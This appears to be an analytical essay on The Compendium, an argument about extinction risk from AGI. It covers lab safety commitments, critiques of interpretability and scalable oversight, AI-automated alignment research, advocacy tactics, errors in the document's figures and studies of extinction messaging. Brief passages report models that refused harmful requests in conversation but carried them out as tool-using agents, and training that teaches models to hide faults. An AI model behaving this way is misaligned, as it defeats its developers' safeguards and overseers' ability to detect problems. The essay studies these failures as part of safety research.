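But The Compendium's concern that companies would rewrite their safety commitments was justified. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Some people later argued that the promise had always depended on what competitors did. One critic, in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling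 Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic's employees had never told him so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, provides for published risk reports, outside review and a safety roadmap, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Competitive pressure therefore overrode the best-known promise of this kind, much as The Compendium's account of the race would predict.

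Later that year Anthropic did slow down a little. On 10 November it announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. In this case it did not wait for proof. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that it based this judgment on what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Three weeks later Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Parekh adds that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models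 to improve safety*.

Häggström (2026), who shares The Compendium's fears, argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Amodei's offer to slow down is inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei has offered to slow to 85 when he needs to stop the car.

### Safety research

The Compendium is nearly as critical of technical research. It argues that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside an AI model, could help companies race faster. It also calls this work insufficient, because completely understanding one model would not explain a whole AI research effort, just as neuroscience does not explain how a company works. A reader agreed that interpretability is insufficient but could not see how it would speed up the race, and the passages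 he quoted do not explain this.

The Compendium also criticizes scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check on their own. It calls scalable oversight another name for "whack-a-mole", in which developers train away each fault as it appears and so learn to hide problems instead of solving them. It adds that scalable oversight helps Anthropic build chatbots and earn money. The reader replied that the term covers too many strategies for one such criticism to fit them all, and this seems right. For example, helping people find mistakes in a model's reasoning is quite different from training the model to stop giving bad answers.

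Some evidence supports the narrower complaint about training faults away, and it suggests that such training works, but unreliably. One commenter objected that training against bad behaviour does carry over to new situations in practice. Another responded with three papers from 2024 in which models that refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when running as agents with access to tools. One Claude model still refused in 85% of cases, however, and the commenter who cited the papers accepted that some smarter models did better.

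### Could people check alignment research done by AI?

Many safety researchers hope that AI will do much of the remaining work on alignment. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats handing over nearly all of the work on managing AI risk as one of the main strategies, and suggests doing so with AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed. The Compendium objects that people would still have to check the results, and compares them to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. Even if checking is easier than discovering, it expects each breakthrough to take years to verify.

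Research by AI has already produced useful results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The researchers could verify this without years of work because they could measure each fault before and after the agents' fixes.

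Many questions in alignment have no such measure, and people must judge whether an idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement with 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model picked the proposal experts preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. So companies cannot yet hand the reviewing to AI as well, and human reviewers are far from perfect even on proposals that people can understand.

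Neither experiment involved a system far more capable than its reviewers, which is the case The Compendium warns about. But the results suggest that the bottleneck is narrower than The Compendium claims. It affects work that nobody can score, such as determining whether a model that passes every test would still behave well once it was powerful enough to ignore its developers.

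## What does it ask of readers, and how has it been used and received?

The last part of The Compendium lists actions readers can take, grouped under communication, coordination and civics. Many of them, such as posting about the risk online and talking about it with family and friends, need no expertise.

Leahy explained the thinking behind such advice at the end of his interview with the Future of Life Institute. People who learn of an enormous danger often feel they must take an equally drastic step, like quitting their job, which he thinks usually ends in burnout. He asks for at most 10% of a listener's attention, perhaps an hour or two a week, and warns that most of the work is boring.

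Leahy knows a man who emails his elected representatives a short summary of the week's AI news, and three of these emails led to meetings. Leahy would like two people in every US state to do the same, which would take only 100 volunteers. He also suggests writing down what kind of future you want, what stands in the way and who could answer your questions. He then suggests finding other people nearby who care about the problem, and building coalitions that include unions, charities and faith groups as well as people from the technology industry.

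Leahy believes politicians are short of attention more than information. Politicians who keep raising a subject that voters find weird may lose their seats, but they can discuss it safely if their constituents keep writing to them about it. He says many of the powerful people he meets have never heard the arguments. At the end of a long meeting, one politician was surprised that Leahy had answered his questions without trying to sell him anything.

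### Is this enough?

One forum reader liked the list of specific actions but found it too small for the problem. The reader noted that The Compendium describes the most important issue in the world, says nearly everyone else is approaching it wrongly, and then recommends posting on Twitter and talking to friends. The reader doubted that anyone would leave a good job in technical safety research for that, and thought stories of people who had done more would be more persuasive. In the reader's view, Geoffrey Hinton and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had recently achieved far more through public and policy work than through research, and about ten less famous people had left technical work within the past year to help policymakers understand AI.

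One of the authors conceded that communication, coordination and civics do not add up to a plan for preventing extinction. He called them bottlenecks and could not see any plan succeeding unless the risk became common knowledge around the world and far more people acted on it. The Compendium therefore covers what people can do today, while *A Narrow Path*, which several Compendium authors support, works backwards from what it would take to stop superintelligence.

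*A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create an international oversight system that could survive rivalry between states, and finally develop the science needed to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

It is doubtful that governments could enforce such a ban. *A path to human autonomy*, an essay with its own plan for surviving advanced AI, argues that a pause on large training runs would push researchers to look for better algorithms, so the first big run after the pause might produce a far more capable model. A ban on using AI to do AI research would have to cover individual researchers as well as the top twenty or so laboratories. A team that looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path* in June 2025 thought that states would need stronger incentives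 to sign the treaty. Public pressure could make governments more willing to sign, so *The Compendium* is right to call it a bottleneck, but public pressure would do little to help governments detect research on a home computer.

The same author also encouraged people to work in government and defend the regulation they think necessary, even when it is politically unpopular. He said his co-authors had different views on governance. He had found many officials glad to have someone explain the technical details, as long as that person asked for nothing in return.

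### How people come across it

An episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast gave The Compendium its best-documented introduction to a wider audience. The episode's page linked to the document, and Leahy told listeners to read it if they wanted the full argument. One podcast platform shows about 5,100 plays for the episode, but not how many listeners followed the link.

Some of the authors discussed their case again in March 2025 on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast for people who follow AI research. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *The Compendium, A full argument about extinction risk from AGI*, also came out as an audio episode. Leahy and colleagues' announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum received one comment.

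A few people and organizations have recommended The Compendium or used it as a source. *A path to human autonomy* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth calling The Compendium probably the best first source to send to policymakers. It is also on the Future of Life Institute's reading list. The Buddhism and AI Initiative, which was planning courses for Buddhist teachers and communities, used it as a source for *Timeline of the AGI Movement*. In a later forum discussion, a commenter who works on data-centre infrastructure cited it for the view that alignment needs an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

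There are no public readership figures for The Compendium, and people who cite it don't necessarily agree with it. *A path to human autonomy* includes Wentworth's praise for it in a reading list but recommends that the US government take over the leading AI companies and build AGI itself under tight security, whereas The Compendium opposes the race to AGI.

ControlAI's campaign, like The Compendium, asks readers to contact their representatives. This overlap is also poor evidence of The Compendium's influence, because Miotti took part in both projects, which would probably make them similar anyway.

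### Reactions to the tone and title

Forum readers liked The Compendium as an overview. One called it a good summary of the subject, another enjoyed it and planned to read *A Narrow Path* next, and a third disagreed with much of it but was glad its authors stated their views so openly. Most of these readers already knew the field, so newcomers might react differently.

Several readers worried about how The Compendium would come across. The prologue includes the saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing. One reader thought this could seem to accuse AI developers of wanting to cause harm, and might convince people that the authors don't understand the situation. They also objected to "machines of hateful competition", since the authors expect AI to be indifferent to people, not hateful. One of the authors answered that the adversarial tone was deliberate, that the rest of the document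 was different, and that they were waiting to see whether it put people off. The tone suits Leahy's aim of forcing a disagreement into the open, but it fits less well with his view that most harm comes from bad systems and not from evil people.

Another reader wanted the introduction to admit early on that the claim sounds crazy and to promise an explanation. One of the authors worried that such hedging would make them seem more uncertain and defensive than they were. But the reader had not asked them to sound less confident, and writers can acknowledge a newcomer's disbelief while still being sure of their conclusion.

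The introduction opens with "A few million years ago, something very strange happened". A commenter warned that this could lose the roughly 40% of Americans who reject evolution, and said the same point about brain size could be made without it. Another replied that the authors should argue from true premises and explain how they had really reached their views. A third suggested separate versions for different audiences. A former creationist thought that removing evolution would gain little, because most religious conservatives deny that humanity can go extinct, and other organisations are better placed to reach them. This view is a problem for Leahy's hope of bringing in faith groups, though the same commenter noted that the US branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, had begun to work with religious organisations.

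The title also put off one reader, who found it grandiose and had felt the same about Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The harshest critic thought most people had already heard about the danger and did not find the case compelling, so a clearer and better-designed version would change nobody's mind. Leahy's experience with politicians suggests the opposite, but he has a stake in the answer, and the people he met were willing to listen.

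### Mistakes in the figures

The best-documented error is the comparison of data centres with 1,000 American households. The reader who challenged it used the example of xAI's data centre in Memphis, which had 100,000 advanced chips and drew about 150 megawatts. An average household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours:

- 10,800 kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.23 kilowatts per household
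- 150,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.23 kilowatts ≈ 120,000 households.

The Colorado Sun (2025) reports similar figures in a fact-check. It puts electricity use at about 10,700 kilowatt-hours per household and reports that a typical large data centre built for AI uses as much electricity as 100,000 households.

The authors had probably confused power, the rate at which a data centre uses electricity, with energy, the total it uses over a period. The reader estimated that training the original GPT-4 took as much energy as 900 to 1,700 households use in a year, depending on the chips. So 1,000 households is a reasonable figure for training one model, but it is far too low for a data centre that runs all year. The mistake weakened the authors' point that power is the most likely limit on AI's growth, because a site that needs as much power as a city is much harder to connect to the grid. There is no record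 of whether they corrected it.

Readers found other slips. The text described a cluster due later in 2024 as the first with 100,000 chips, although xAI already had one running. It also repeated an estimate that the cost of training to a given level of performance had fallen a hundredfold in each of the previous two years. One reader doubted this because it implied that a GPT-4 that had cost $100 million to train would cost only $10,000 by March 2025. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the only commenter was confused by a footnote that gave a training cost per million tokens, since the cost also depends on model size and chip efficiency.

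The Compendium's argument about extinction risk does not depend on any of these numbers, but the errors matter because its intended readers know little about AI and would have trouble spotting them.

### Do warnings of extinction persuade people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause human extinction but advise against leading with it. They write for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. They also drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

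The paper gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth even when highly educated and aware of this bias, and they struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The second is a particular problem for The Compendium, which is written for newcomers and argues that AI could go from human level to beyond all human science within months.

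A later trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, supports the same conclusion. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI in March 2026, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored lowest at 14. The scores seem to be relative to the top theme, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people acted.

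The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a small Pennsylvania town's petition, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes less effort than joining a march, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but the townspeople did have a specific project they could stop.

Reading about extinction seems to change what people believe. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot with 100 participants, people spent an average of about three minutes with explanations of catastrophic risk. Wilson reports that afterwards 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Asking people directly whether an explanation has changed their minds probably inflates such numbers.

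Better evidence comes from a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a short talk by Soares, a longer conversation that included counterarguments, and questions. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates moved most, with nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

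The audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, and one of the researchers was promoting his own book. The survey also measured opinions immediately after the event, not what people did later. Still, the event is closer than the message tests to how people use The Compendium, because the event and the report both depend on people choosing to spend time with a full argument.

The book and The Compendium both explain the danger to general readers. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and led to events at bookshops and universities. The Compendium is free, easy to send to a politician and open to revision. It also gives more of its space to the companies in the race and to what readers can do about them. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that the sentence used as the book's title may catch people's attention but then lead most of them to dismiss the message.

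Whether that matters to The Compendium depends on which readers it has to persuade. Leahy's hundred letter-writers would be a small, motivated group, and the research does not suggest they would be hard to find. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. But the authors also say any successful plan needs action on a far larger scale, and the message tests are discouraging about reaching that scale.

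Warnings of extinction from AI reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that his post drew more than 110 million views, and that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly supported him. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on the dangers of AI. No introductory text has drawn as much attention as this warning from inside the industry, although Axios adds that Americans were already turning against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres.
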